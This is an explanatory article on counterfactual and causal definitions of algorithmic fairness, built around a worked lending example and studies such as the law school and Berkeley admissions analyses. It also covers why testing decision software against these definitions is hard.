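# Counterfactual and causal fairness: the definitions, and the difficulty of testing software against them

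## Background: protected attributes, causal models and counterfactuals

Lenders use software that typically takes in an applicant's record, including a credit score, and approves or refuses the loan. An applicant who is refused may want to know whether race or sex affected the decision, and whether that made it unfair. Researchers have proposed many definitions of unfairness for such programs. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the definition central to this subject, which is that a decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group.

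Protected attributes are characteristics, such as race, sex and age, on which a decision should not depend in a forbidden way. The definitions differ on which ways are forbidden. Kusner and colleagues leave the choice of protected attributes to whoever applies their definition. Below, A stands for the protected attribute and, to keep the arithmetic simple, has only two values, 0 and 1.

### Group and individual definitions

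Some fairness definitions compare whole groups. Demographic parity holds when each group receives the favourable decision at the same rate, that is, when P(approve | A = 0) = P(approve | A = 1). *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, which holds when approval rates are equal across groups both among people who would repay and among people who would default.

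An auditor can check either of these from a list of decisions, group memberships and repayments, which is often all an outsider has. The auditor does not need access to the program or a theory of how the applicants got their scores. But quite different situations can produce the same list, and Hardt and colleagues prove that no test of this kind, including their own, can tell such situations apart. They also point out, following earlier work, that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the percentages match. If the lender turned down a qualified person in the second group, that person would have a real complaint that the approval rates would not reveal.

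Individual definitions of fairness are meant to address that complaint. The best-known one requires similar decisions for similar people, so someone has to decide who counts as similar. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) object in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* that this replaces the problem of defining fairness with that of defining a fair measure of similarity. So many features vary with race or sex that a measure built from them can easily let some discrimination back in. Hiding the protected attribute from the program does not solve this either because, as Hardt and colleagues note, a program can often predict the attribute from the remaining features.

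Counterfactual fairness is also an individual definition, but it compares each applicant with the same applicant under a different value of A, rather than with a similar person. Working out what else about the applicant would have been different requires a causal model.

### Causal models

A structural causal model is a set of equations giving how each variable arises from its causes and from unobserved background variables. In the notation that Kusner and colleagues use, the model has three parts: the observed variables V, the background variables U, and a function for each observed variable,

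V_i = f_i(parents of V_i, U_i),

where the parents are the other observed variables that directly affect V_i. A probability distribution over U completes the model. All the randomness sits in U. Once U has a definite value, the equations settle everything else, so a value of U amounts to a description of one particular person.

The causal graph is the same model without the equations. It has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, but it does not show the size or form of the effect.

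An invented lender will serve as the example from here on. Its applicants have a protected attribute A and a credit score X, and the score arises like this:

X = 50 + 10A + U

U represents everything else about an applicant that affects the score. It is independent of A and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. Scores therefore average 50 among applicants with A = 0 and 60 among those with A = 1. The equation does not show why being in the second group adds ten points. The reason might be better schools, kinder employers or a quirk in how the credit bureau keeps its files.

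The graph for this model has a single arrow, A → X. If the lender bases its decision on the score, the graph becomes A → X → decision, and X is a mediator, a feature that A affects and that affects the decision.

Real cases are usually more complicated, mostly because of confounding, where two variables are correlated because they share a cause, without either causing the other. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) gives an example from criminal justice, where courts use scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Race is the protected attribute, the defendant's prior criminal record is a mediator, and birthplace is a confounder. Birthplace is associated with race, possibly through a history of segregation, and also affects the score.

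An intervention is the operation that separates causes from mere associations. To intervene on a variable in a model, one deletes its equation and puts a constant in its place, leaving all the other equations alone. The usual notation is do(A = 1), as against plain A = 1 for cases where A merely happened to be 1. Loftus and colleagues illustrate the difference with three linear equations. If every coefficient in them is 1, and A can for the moment be any number, they read:

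Z = U_Z  
A = Z + U_A  
Y = A + Z + U_Y

The three background variables are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If we observe A = 2, we should expect Y to be 3, because a high A suggests a high Z (the best guess for Z is 1) and Z also adds to Y directly. Setting A to 2 tells us nothing about Z, so we should then expect Y to be only 2, and the difference of 1 is due to confounding.

### Three levels of causal question

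In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions about data into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) still uses these levels, under the names seeing, doing and imagining. The levels apply to the lender as follows.

| Level | Question | What an answer takes |
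|---|---|---|
| Association | What is the average score among applicants with A = 1? | Records |
| Intervention | What would the average score be if everyone had A = 1? | An experiment, or records plus enough of the causal graph |
| Counterfactual | This applicant has A = 0 and a score of 55. What would the score have been with A = 1? | The equations, or at least some facts about them |

A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those at lower levels, but not necessarily those at higher levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses a medical example to show why.

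In an invented population, a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. Of the resistant people, 95% have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every non-resistant patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

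The drug does harm on average. If a health official gave it to everybody, 25% would survive, and if the official gave it to nobody, 40% would. Yet in the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients survived, compared with 32% of untreated ones. The drug looks good in the records because doctors mostly give it to people with high blood pressure, and those people are resistant. Resistance is the confounder, and collecting more records of the same kind would make the misleading figures more precise without correcting them.

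In this case someone who knows the causal graph can still get the right answer without an experiment. Resistance influences who gets the drug only by way of blood pressure, and blood pressure is on file. So an analyst can work out survival among the treated separately for patients with and without high blood pressure, and then weight the two figures by how common each condition is in the whole population:

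P(survive | do(drug)) = 1.00 × 0.2375 + 0.016 × 0.7625 ≈ 0.25

A quantity is identifiable when the available data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Otherwise, no amount of data will determine that value. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022), the effect of an intervention is identifiable if the graph is known and there are no hidden confounders.

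The step from intervention to counterfactual is harder, because a counterfactual concerns people to whom something has already happened. One such question is whether the drug would have saved the patients who went without it and died. Pearl points out that nobody can rerun the experiment on the same subjects with the treatment reversed. Bareinboim and colleagues can answer the question only because they wrote the equations themselves. In their model, the drug would have saved about 2% of the patients who went without it and died, and killed about 90% of those who went without it and lived.

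Even a perfect randomised trial can leave this kind of question unanswered. Suppose half the patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. The treatment may do nothing to anyone, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. The trial's results are the same either way, but a treated patient who died would have died anyway in the first case and would have lived in the second. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost every structural causal model, complete information at one level leaves some questions at the level above unanswered. One of their examples of a question that no experiment can answer is whether a person who got a promotion would still have got it with a different gender. The question of whether a loan decision was counterfactually fair has the same form.

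### Abduction, action and prediction

Kusner and colleagues, following Pearl, set out a three-step procedure for working out a counterfactual from the equations. Suppose an applicant to the invented lender has A = 0 and a score of 55, and we want to know what the score would have been with A = 1.

1. Abduction: use what is known about the applicant to infer the background variables. Here 55 = 50 + 10 × 0 + U, so U = 5.
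2. Action: intervene on the attribute, replacing whatever determined A with A = 1.
3. Prediction: run the equations again with the inferred U. The score comes to 50 + 10 × 1 + 5 = 65.

The answer is 65, although the average score among applicants with A = 1 is 60. This applicant scored five points above the average for A = 0, and those five points carry over because they belong to U, which A does not influence. According to Kaddour and colleagues, an intervention leaves the background variables with their population distribution, whereas a counterfactual first updates that distribution on what actually happened to the individual. In the lending example, the answer to the first two questions in the table is 60, since nothing confounds A and X, and the answer to the third is 65.

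The abduction step was unusually easy here because one equation with one unknown gives a single value for U. In richer models, many values of the background variables fit the same record, so abduction yields a probability distribution over them, and the prediction is also a distribution of scores.

The lender is choosing between two programs.

- Program P approves when X is at least 60.
- Program Q approves when X − 10A is at least 53.

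Program P never uses A. Program Q takes ten points off the score of every applicant with A = 1 before comparing it with the threshold. Program P refuses the applicant with A = 0 and a score of 55, and Program Q approves the same applicant.

### Testing a program

SWEBOK, a general guide to software engineering, defines software testing in *Chapter 4* as running a program on a finite set of chosen inputs to check that it behaves as expected. In black-box testing, the tester sees only the program's inputs and outputs, not its code or internal data. A test oracle is the rule for deciding whether an output is right or wrong. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the difficulty of finding an oracle as a bottleneck for automated testing as a whole.

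Fairness makes the oracle problem worse. An ordinary oracle can usually judge one output at a time; for example, a program that squares numbers should return 9 when given 3. But no one can tell from a single refusal whether a lending program discriminates. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers, observe that the tester has to consider inputs and outputs from different demographic groups together, and that different definitions of fairness can call for different oracles, some of which conflict. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) lists choosing a suitable oracle among the difficulties practitioners still face.

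A test of an individual definition normally uses a pair of inputs. The easy way to make the second input is to copy the first and change only A. For the applicant above, that gives A = 1 with a score of 55, but counterfactual fairness requires A = 1 with a score of 65. The 65 comes from an equation for how people acquire credit scores, and a tester cannot learn that equation by running either program.

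## Counterfactual fairness and the inputs it requires

### The definition

Kusner and colleagues write Ŷ for a program's output and X for the person's observed features other than A. Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) stands for the output the program would give if the attribute had been a′ and the background variables had been the same. A program is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and attribute a,

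P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every value a′ that the attribute could take.

The facts after the vertical bar are the same on both sides. They describe the actual person and are used to infer U. The left side gives the probability of each output in the actual world, and the right side gives it for the same person with a different A, including any changes that A causes in the other features. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) gives the example of a 27-year-old with a 60% probability of getting a loan. The question is whether the probability would still be 60% if the applicant had been a woman. If sex affects income, her income might also be different.

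The applicant with A = 0 and a score of 55 would have scored 65 with A = 1. Program P refuses at 55 and would approve at 65, so it is not counterfactually fair. Program Q compares 55 − 0 with its threshold of 53 in the actual world, and 65 − 10 with the same threshold in the counterfactual one. Both results are 55, so Q approves in both worlds.

One such applicant is enough for P to fail, but Q must treat every applicant this way to pass. Q passes even though it reads A, because X − 10A always equals 50 + U, so Q approves exactly those applicants whose U is at least 3, whatever their A. Program P never reads A, but it approves applicants with A = 0 when U is at least 10 and applicants with A = 1 when U is at least 0. About 48% of applicants have a U between 0 and 10 and would get a different decision from P if their A were different, so P fails.

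*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes how to summarise such results by counting the refusals that would become approvals and the approvals that would become refusals. Under Program P, about 49% of the refused applicants with A = 0 would have got the loan with A = 1, and about 95% of the approved applicants with A = 1 would have lost it with A = 0. For Program Q, both figures are zero.

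### One person, not two similar people

Comparing two applicants with the same features can give a different answer. An applicant with A = 1 and an actual score of 55 has U = −5, so they are below average for their group, while an applicant with A = 0 and the same score is above average for theirs. Program Q refuses the first and approves the second. Kusner and colleagues accept that a counterfactually fair program will often treat such applicants differently. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, calls the comparison nonsensical as a measure of A's effect on a person, because the same person with a different A would generally have had a different X.

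A weaker requirement would be that the approval rate be the same if everyone had A = 0 as if everyone had A = 1. Loftus and colleagues show that a program could meet this requirement even though every decision depends on A. Like the treatment that may save half the patients and kill the other half, the program could approve half the population only if they have A = 1 and the other half only if they have A = 0.

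The definition compares probabilities rather than final outcomes, so a lender who tossed a coin for every applicant would satisfy it, even though the coin might have landed differently in the other world. Kusner and colleagues considered a stricter version, in which the two outputs must be identical with certainty, but decided against it, partly because they were not sure that this extra randomness is unfair. Programs P and Q involve no randomness, so each satisfies either both versions or neither.

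### The red car

Kusner and colleagues introduce the idea with an insurer that wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive driving, which the insurer cannot observe, causes accidents and also makes people prefer red cars. Members of one race are more likely to drive red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. The graph is

race → red car ← aggressive driving → accidents

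If members of one race are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to have accidents, an insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge them, even if it never asked about race. Researchers call leaving out the protected attribute "fairness through unawareness", and in this example it creates unfairness that did not exist before.

The linear version shows why. Let X = αA + βU and Y = γU, where X is a numerical stand-in for the colour of the car, Y is the accident rate, and none of the coefficients is zero. If the insurer fits a least-squares prediction of Y using X alone, the result is a multiple of X, which changes whenever A does. If it uses both X and A, the result is

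Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU

The second term subtracts what A contributed to X, leaving only aggressive driving. Program Q's "− 10A" does the same. The insurer needs to know a driver's race to judge how strongly a red car indicates that driver's aggression.

Adding A to the inputs works here because race has no effect on accidents, but it does not work in general. In another of their examples, a city predicts crime from arrest records to decide where to send police. Segregated housing makes a resident's neighbourhood depend on race, and neighbourhoods with more police produce more arrests. A predictor fitted to race and neighbourhood would predict more arrests in heavily policed areas, so it would still give residents different predictions according to race. Kusner and colleagues would instead base the prediction on U, which here covers the socioeconomic factors and policing practices that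 influence both where people live and how likely they are to be arrested.

### The lemma on non-descendants

A variable is a descendant of A if the arrows of the causal graph lead from A to it, directly or through other variables. Kusner and colleagues prove that any program that uses only non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair. The background variables are non-descendants, since nothing in the model causes them.

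The proof follows the three steps of abduction, action and prediction. Abduction uses the same facts about the person for both worlds, so both start from the same distribution over U. The action step changes only A. In the prediction step, the equation for a non-descendant contains neither A nor anything that A affects, so the variable and anything a program computes from it are the same in both worlds.

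The lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary. Program Q uses the credit score, which is a descendant of A, but it is still counterfactually fair because A's contribution cancels out. Kusner and colleagues warn that such a cancellation will not usually happen by itself. It is safer to infer U first and then build the program on U and any observed features that A does not affect.

### Equal approval rates and accurate predictions

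Program Q approves about 27% of each group, while Program P approves about 2% of applicants with A = 0 and 50% of those with A = 1. So Q satisfies demographic parity as well. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change will make any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. If they were right, testers could compare approval rates between groups and would not need a causal model.

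Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper with three others, replies that neither criterion implies the other. A lender who approves the top 27% of applicants with A = 0 and the bottom 27% of those with A = 1 gives both groups the same approval rate, but the applicant with a score of 55 gets the loan with A = 0 and would lose it with A = 1. Conversely, in the court example, birthplace is associated with race but race does not affect birthplace. A program that used only birthplace would be counterfactually fair by the lemma, but it could still give the two races very different rates. The criteria agree on Program Q because A and X together determine U exactly, and U is independent of A. Silva seems to be right, because the equivalence holds only under causal assumptions of that kind, which someone has to supply.

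Counterfactual fairness also does not require accuracy, as the coin toss shows, and a program that predicts perfectly may violate it. Suppose some customers avoid businesses whose owners belong to a certain ethnic group, so those businesses default more often. A program that predicted every default correctly would not be counterfactually fair, because some of its predictions would have been different had the owner belonged to another group.

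This leads to an objection that Silva takes more seriously than the technical ones. The risk of default is real, whoever is to blame for it, so approving the loan may not help such an applicant. Silva answers that the applicant is not certain to default, that the lender can still use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, and that governments or charities could carry part of the risk. The last part matters most, because borrowers who default still owe the debt if nobody shares the risk, and the lender does not control whether anyone does.

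### The inputs

To reach its verdicts on P and Q, the procedure drew on five things besides the programs themselves.

| Input | In the lending example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Protected attributes | A | Deciding what to change |
| Causal graph | A → X | Finding which features change with A |
| Structural equations | X = 50 + 10A + U | Working out how much they change |
| Distribution of U | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 5, independent of A | Weighing the values of U that fit a record |
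| The person's observed features | A = 0, X = 55 | Inferring this person's U |

The tester must also be able to find out what the program would decide about the counterfactual record, which here has A = 1 and a score of 65.

The choice of protected attributes can change whether a program counts as counterfactually fair. The definition permits a program to use the causes of A, as in the birthplace case. Kusner and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this unfair should protect those causes too. If race is protected, then the mother's race probably should be as well. Some later authors read this suggestion as a formal requirement, but Silva says it never was one.

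Testing for counterfactual fairness requires the structural equations as well as the graph. Suppose the score equation were X = 50 + 4A + U. The graph would still be A → X, but the applicant with a score of 55 would have scored 59 with A = 1. Program P would refuse the applicant in both worlds. Program Q would approve in the actual world and refuse in the counterfactual one, since 59 − 10 is 49. The fairness verdict on each program for this applicant would therefore be reversed. Here a tester could estimate the coefficient from the average scores of the two groups, but in general neither records nor experiments can confirm structural equations.

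Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi note in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) that applying a causal definition of fairness requires a dataset and a causal graph. Sometimes these are enough to identify the quantity the definition requires. When they are not, an evaluator can still estimate it from a complete causal model that includes the unobserved variables, if such a model is available.

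Usually nobody has a causal model of the data. Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, used four public datasets and knew of an existing causal model for only one. For the other three they used LiNGAM, an algorithm that estimates a causal graph from the data, assuming linear relationships and noise that is not normally distributed. They then deleted every arrow with a weight below 0.1. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) and *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) also use LiNGAM. The 2026 paper uses it to make the procedure fully automatic, and cautions that the structure it recovers is consistent with the data but not necessarily the true one.

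### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a counterfactually fair program. Each requires stronger assumptions than the one before but lets the program use more information.

**Level 1** uses only observed features that A does not affect. The designer needs to know which features A affects, but needs no equations or background variables. But race and sex affect so much of a person's life that few features may be left. The invented lender would have none, since its only feature is the score.

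Kim and Kim used Level 1 on three of their datasets. One recorded mathematics grades at two Portuguese secondary schools, with gender as the protected attribute. They compared the predictions for male and female students using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one distribution has to move to become the other. The distance was 0.73 with all features, 0.74 when they dropped only gender, and 0.12 when they also dropped the features that gender affected. With Open University data, where the protected attribute was disability, also dropping the affected features made almost no difference (0.0342 against 0.0337). These distances compare one group of students with another, so they measure something close to demographic parity. Whether the programs are counterfactually fair depends on the lemma, and therefore on whether LiNGAM found the right arrows.

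**Level 2** adds unobserved variables that influence the observed features with some randomness. The features then serve as evidence about these variables, and the program uses the resulting distribution, P(U | x, a). Someone has to argue, from knowledge of the field, that the variables exist and that A does not affect them. Silva complains that researchers often skip this argument and treat any quantity their mathematics produces as a real cause.

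In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) work at this level because complete causal graphs are often unavailable. In their running example, a student's coursework depends on ability, gender and luck, such as a distracting neighbour on the day of the homework. The counterfactual student has the same ability but a fresh draw of luck. They prove that, in this model, counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity among students of equal ability. To achieve it, they rank each student's predicted grade among students of the same gender and ability, then assign the average, across genders, of the grades at that rank.

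**Level 3** assumes that the equations involve no randomness once the background variables are fixed. Often, each feature equals some function of its causes plus an error term, which the designer can calculate exactly and feed to the program. The lending example, where U = X − 50 − 10A, is at this level. A Level 3 program can use everything about the score that A does not explain, but the designer has to assume that this remainder would have been exactly the same had the person's A been different.

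### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 law schools in the United States. The task was to predict first-year grades (FYA) from undergraduate grades (GPA) and entrance exam scores (LSAT), with race and sex as the protected attributes.

They believed that race and sex influenced all three scores, which ruled out Level 1. For Level 2 they postulated an unobserved variable K, the student's "knowledge", independent of race (R) and sex (S):

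K ~ Normal(0, 1)  
GPA ~ Normal(b₁ + k₁K + r₁R + s₁S, σ)  
LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b₂ + k₂K + r₂R + s₂S))  
FYA ~ Normal(k₃K + r₃R + s₃S, 1)

They estimated the coefficients from the data, inferred a distribution of K for each student, and predicted first-year grades from K alone. They called this predictor Fair K. For Level 3, they predicted each student's GPA and LSAT from race and sex and kept the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted scores. Fair Add predicts first-year grades from these residuals. The table gives the root mean squared error of these two predictors and two ordinary ones on the 20% of students they set aside for testing.

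| Predictor | What it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

Compared with the full predictor, Fair K raised the error by about 6% and Fair Add by about 5%, so the stronger assumptions of Level 3 improved accuracy slightly. But the errors measure distance from the students' actual first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues regard as biased, so a fair predictor's output should differ from some of them.

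They also tested the two ordinary predictors for counterfactual fairness. Assuming that the knowledge model was true, they fitted it to the survey and used it to generate artificial students, once with their original race and sex and once with a different race or sex. Then they compared the predictions for the two sets. Changing race noticeably shifted the full predictor's predictions, but changing sex hardly did. The unaware predictor showed a similar pattern with smaller shifts. The result for sex follows from the fitted coefficients, which were almost the same for men and women (0.93 and 1.06 for GPA, 1.1 and 1.1 for the LSAT).

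So the test shows what the ordinary predictors would do in a world that worked like the knowledge model. It could not have produced evidence against the model, because the model generated every counterfactual student. Fair K would have passed however wrong the model was about real students, because it uses only K, which the model assumes is a non-descendant of race and sex. Fair Add is fair under its own model of the same students, but it might not have passed this test, because race multiplies the expected LSAT score in the knowledge model, and subtracting a group average does not fully undo a multiplication.

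Kusner and colleagues anticipated the charge of circularity and rejected it. They wrote that researchers usually evaluate causal methods on simulated data to see how the methods perform on limited samples when the assumptions hold, and that checking the assumptions is a separate task with its own literature. This is a reasonable defence of the study as a demonstration of a method, but it does not help a tester who wants to know whether a particular law school's software treats its applicants fairly, because most of that tester's work is checking the assumptions.

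Generali Lince and colleagues rebuilt Fair K on the law school data for Black and White students. Its error was 1.086 times that of their ordinary predictor, and the gap between the two groups' predictions almost disappeared. They then replaced the knowledge variable with one that a neural network had extracted from the same data. The error fell to 1.003 times that of the ordinary predictor, but about 69% of the gap remained. A likely reason is that the extracted variable still contains information about race, a possibility they mention as a limitation of their method.

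## Causal fairness by pathway: direct, indirect and spurious effects

Counterfactual fairness forbids every effect of the protected attribute on a decision, but many people object only to effects through certain routes. The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which in the autumn of 1973 admitted about 44% of its 8,442 male applicants and 35% of its 4,321 female applicants. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell looked at each department separately in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975) and found no significant difference between the sexes. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

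Sex could have affected admission by two routes:

sex → admission  
sex → department → admission

A committee that marks women down creates a direct effect of sex on admission. Sex can also affect admission through department, even if every committee ignores sex, because applicants choose where to apply, though social pressure may influence their choices. Counterfactual fairness does not distinguish between these two effects. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in this setting, so a university with a gap like Berkeley's would violate both even if no committee considered sex.

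American law makes a similar distinction, as Plečko and Bareinboim explain in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022). Disparate treatment means using a protected attribute to make the decision, while disparate impact occurs when a rule that never mentions the attribute disadvantages one group. Such a rule may still be lawful if the organisation needs it to do its work, a defence called business necessity.

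In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models* (2022), Chockler and Halpern imagine a bank that wants to consider salary when it makes loans, although salary varies with sex. The bank might argue that without salary its decisions would be so bad that it would stop lending. They also cite a harder case, in which a state government prefers budget analysts from prestigious universities because their graduates have done best in the past. This preference puts African-American applicants at a disadvantage. A causal model cannot settle whether a university's rank is an acceptable reason, so someone has to decide.

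### Resolving variables and proxies

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call a variable "resolving" if A influences it in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision exhibits unresolved discrimination if the causal graph has a directed path from A to the decision that does not pass through a resolving variable. If department is resolving in the Berkeley graph, admission exhibits unresolved discrimination exactly when the graph has an arrow from sex to admission. If nothing is resolving, the path through department also counts as unresolved discrimination. The definition depends only on the arrows, not on how strong the effects are or whether they cancel.

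This approach treats every route as suspect until someone justifies it. Kilbertus and colleagues also offer the opposite approach, which accepts every route unless it passes through a proxy. By a proxy they mean a variable that A affects and that we think should not influence the decision, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home. A program exhibits no proxy discrimination based on a proxy N if

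P(decision | do(N = n)) = P(decision | do(N = n′))

for all values n and n′. One attraction of this definition is that it is much easier to say what changing a name would involve than what changing a person's race would.

Suppose interviewers give two extra points to applicants with familiar-sounding names, and a hiring program uses the interview rating. The graph has the path A → name → rating → decision and an arrow from A directly to the rating, which represents every other way A affects interviews. A program that uses only the rating exhibits proxy discrimination, although it never sees a name. It could avoid this if it saw the names and subtracted the two points. Its decisions might still vary with A through the direct arrow, which this definition permits. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that hiding the proxy from the program prevents proxy discrimination if the proxy does not affect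 any of the program's other inputs.

Other researchers use the word differently. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys notions based on statistical association, causal effects and intentions, and concludes that the term has no single clear definition. Chockler and Halpern object that a proxy need not be an effect of A. For example, the religion of someone's parents is a good proxy for that person's religion, but is a cause of it.

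### Path-specific fairness

Labelling variables is sometimes too crude, because the same variable can lie on both an acceptable path and an unacceptable one. Suppose someone accepts the path A → education → income → decision, but not A → income → decision, which exists because employers pay one group less for the same work. Income is on both paths, so labelling it a resolving variable would permit both.

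Path-specific definitions label whole paths instead. Nabi and Shpitser proposed one in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (2018), and Chiappa another in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2019). The calculation uses the changed value of A along the forbidden paths and the original value everywhere else. If only the direct path is forbidden at Berkeley, this amounts to a thought experiment of Pearl's, quoted by Bhadane and colleagues, in which all the female applicants keep their choice of department but change the sex on the application form. The admissions process is fair in this sense if the change would not affect the probability of admission.

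The pathway-based definition is the most flexible, but someone has to judge whether each path to the decision is fair. Kilbertus and colleagues call that tedious in practice, and think resolving variables and proxies cover most of the relevant cases.

### Dividing a gap between groups

An analyst may also want to know how much of the gap between two groups comes from each kind of route. Plečko and Bareinboim's standard fairness model is a template for this purpose. It sorts the variables into four kinds:

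- the protected attribute, A
- confounders, Z, which are associated with A but which A does not affect
- mediators, W, which A may affect
- the outcome, Y, such as a loan decision

The graph has arrows A → W → Y and A → Y, and arrows from Z to both W and Y. A two-headed arrow between A and Z represents their association, whose causes may be unrecorded.

One of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples is a program that predicts reoffending for the courts of Broward County, Florida. Race is A, age and sex are the confounders, and the mediators are juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. The program was 9 percentage points more likely to classify non-white defendants as high-risk than white defendants. To divide up that gap, the analyst has to say which variables are confounders and which are mediators, but not how the variables within each set affect one another, because Plečko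 and Bareinboim prove that arrows within a set make no difference to the averages below.

Let Y(a, W(b)) stand for the decision if Y responded directly to A = a while the mediators took the values they would have had with A = b. The division follows Zhang and Bareinboim's *Fairness in Decision-Making* (2018):

Gap = P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0)

Direct effect = P(Y(1, W(0)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y(0, W(0)) = 1 | A = 0)

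Indirect effect = P(Y(1, W(1)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y(1, W(0)) = 1 | A = 0)

Spurious effect = P(Y(1, W(1)) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y(1, W(1)) = 1 | A = 0)

The three effects add up to the gap because the terms in the middle cancel. Plečko and Bareinboim measure the indirect and spurious effects in the opposite direction, and so subtract them. The direct and indirect effects both concern people whose actual attribute is A = 0. The spurious effect compares the outcomes that two different groups of people would have under the same value of A, so any difference must come from the confounders.

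"Spurious" here means only that A does not cause the difference, which may still be unfair. Plečko and Bareinboim mention redlining, where lenders turn down applicants because of where they live. Like birthplace in the court example, address may be associated with race without being an effect of it, and the resulting difference in lending would be part of the spurious effect.

These averages are identifiable if the template is right and there is no hidden confounding, apart from whatever links A and Z. The population must also contain people with every relevant combination of A, Z and W. The direct effect is then

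Σ_z Σ_w [P(Y = 1 | A = 1, z, w) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0, z, w)] × P(w | A = 0, z) × P(z | A = 0)

To estimate the direct effect, the analyst compares approval rates between the two groups among people with the same confounders and mediators, then averages the differences over the group with A = 0. This does not require knowing the structural equations. But if a hidden cause affects both the mediators and the outcome, the records no longer determine how much of the effect is direct. Even without hidden causes, they generally do not determine the effects for an individual.

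An average can also hide discrimination. In an example from Plečko and Bareinboim, a company prefers men among its younger applicants and women among its older ones, by 20 percentage points in each case. Half the applicants are young, so the average direct effect is zero. Calculating the effect separately for each age group reveals both preferences.

Plečko and Bareinboim use these effects to test for disparate treatment and disparate impact, the two legal doctrines. The analyst estimates the direct effect with a 95% confidence interval and treats an interval that excludes zero as evidence of disparate treatment. For disparate impact, the analyst tests the indirect and spurious effects the same way, but skips the indirect effect if business necessity covers the mediators, and skips the spurious effect if business necessity covers the confounders.

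### Programs P and Q

The invented lender has no confounders, so its spurious effects are zero. Program Q judges applicants by an adjusted score, X − 10A. For the applicant with A = 0 and a score of 55, changing A to 1 while keeping the score at 55 lowers the adjusted score to 45, so the direct effect is −10 points. If the score then rises to 65, as it would have with A = 1, the adjusted score returns to 55, so the indirect effect is +10 points and cancels the direct effect, as it does for every applicant.

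The table gives the same effects as changes in the approval rate, in percentage points.

| | Direct | Indirect | Spurious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program P | 0 | +48 | 0 | +48 |
| Program Q | −27 | +27 | 0 | 0 |

Q satisfies a rule against any total effect and P violates it, but the results are reversed under a rule against direct effects. The rule against unresolved discrimination gives the same results as the direct-effect rule if the score is a resolving variable. If it isn't, both programs violate the rule against unresolved discrimination. Q does so even though its effects cancel out, because it still has an arrow from A to the decision.

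Plečko and Bareinboim consider this kind of cancellation a serious fault in counterfactual fairness. They imagine a company where women do better work than men, but an executive's unconscious bias adds to men's salaries. The two effects are the same size, so each woman earns exactly what she would have earned as a man. The company therefore satisfies counterfactual fairness, although it underpays women for their work.

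On the other hand, Kusner and colleagues' insurer seems right to allow for race, which it has to do to interpret the colour of a car. The difference is that women's better work is a good reason to pay them more, whereas a preference for red cars that comes with race is unrelated to accidents. So whether Program Q is fair depends on why applicants with A = 1 score ten points higher. Q corrects an error if the cause is a quirk in the credit bureau's files, but penalises these applicants for their group if they really are more likely to repay. Q might raise legal problems either way, because it uses A to make the decision.

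### Testing the Berkeley admissions

Given some assumptions, statisticians can test the claim that sex affected admission at Berkeley only through the choice of department. Bhadane and colleagues begin with the usual assumptions that sex may affect the choice of department, that both may affect admission, and that there are no hidden common causes. Under these assumptions, if sex has no direct effect, men and women who apply to the same department must have the same chance of getting in. Bickel and colleagues' data gave no reason to reject this.

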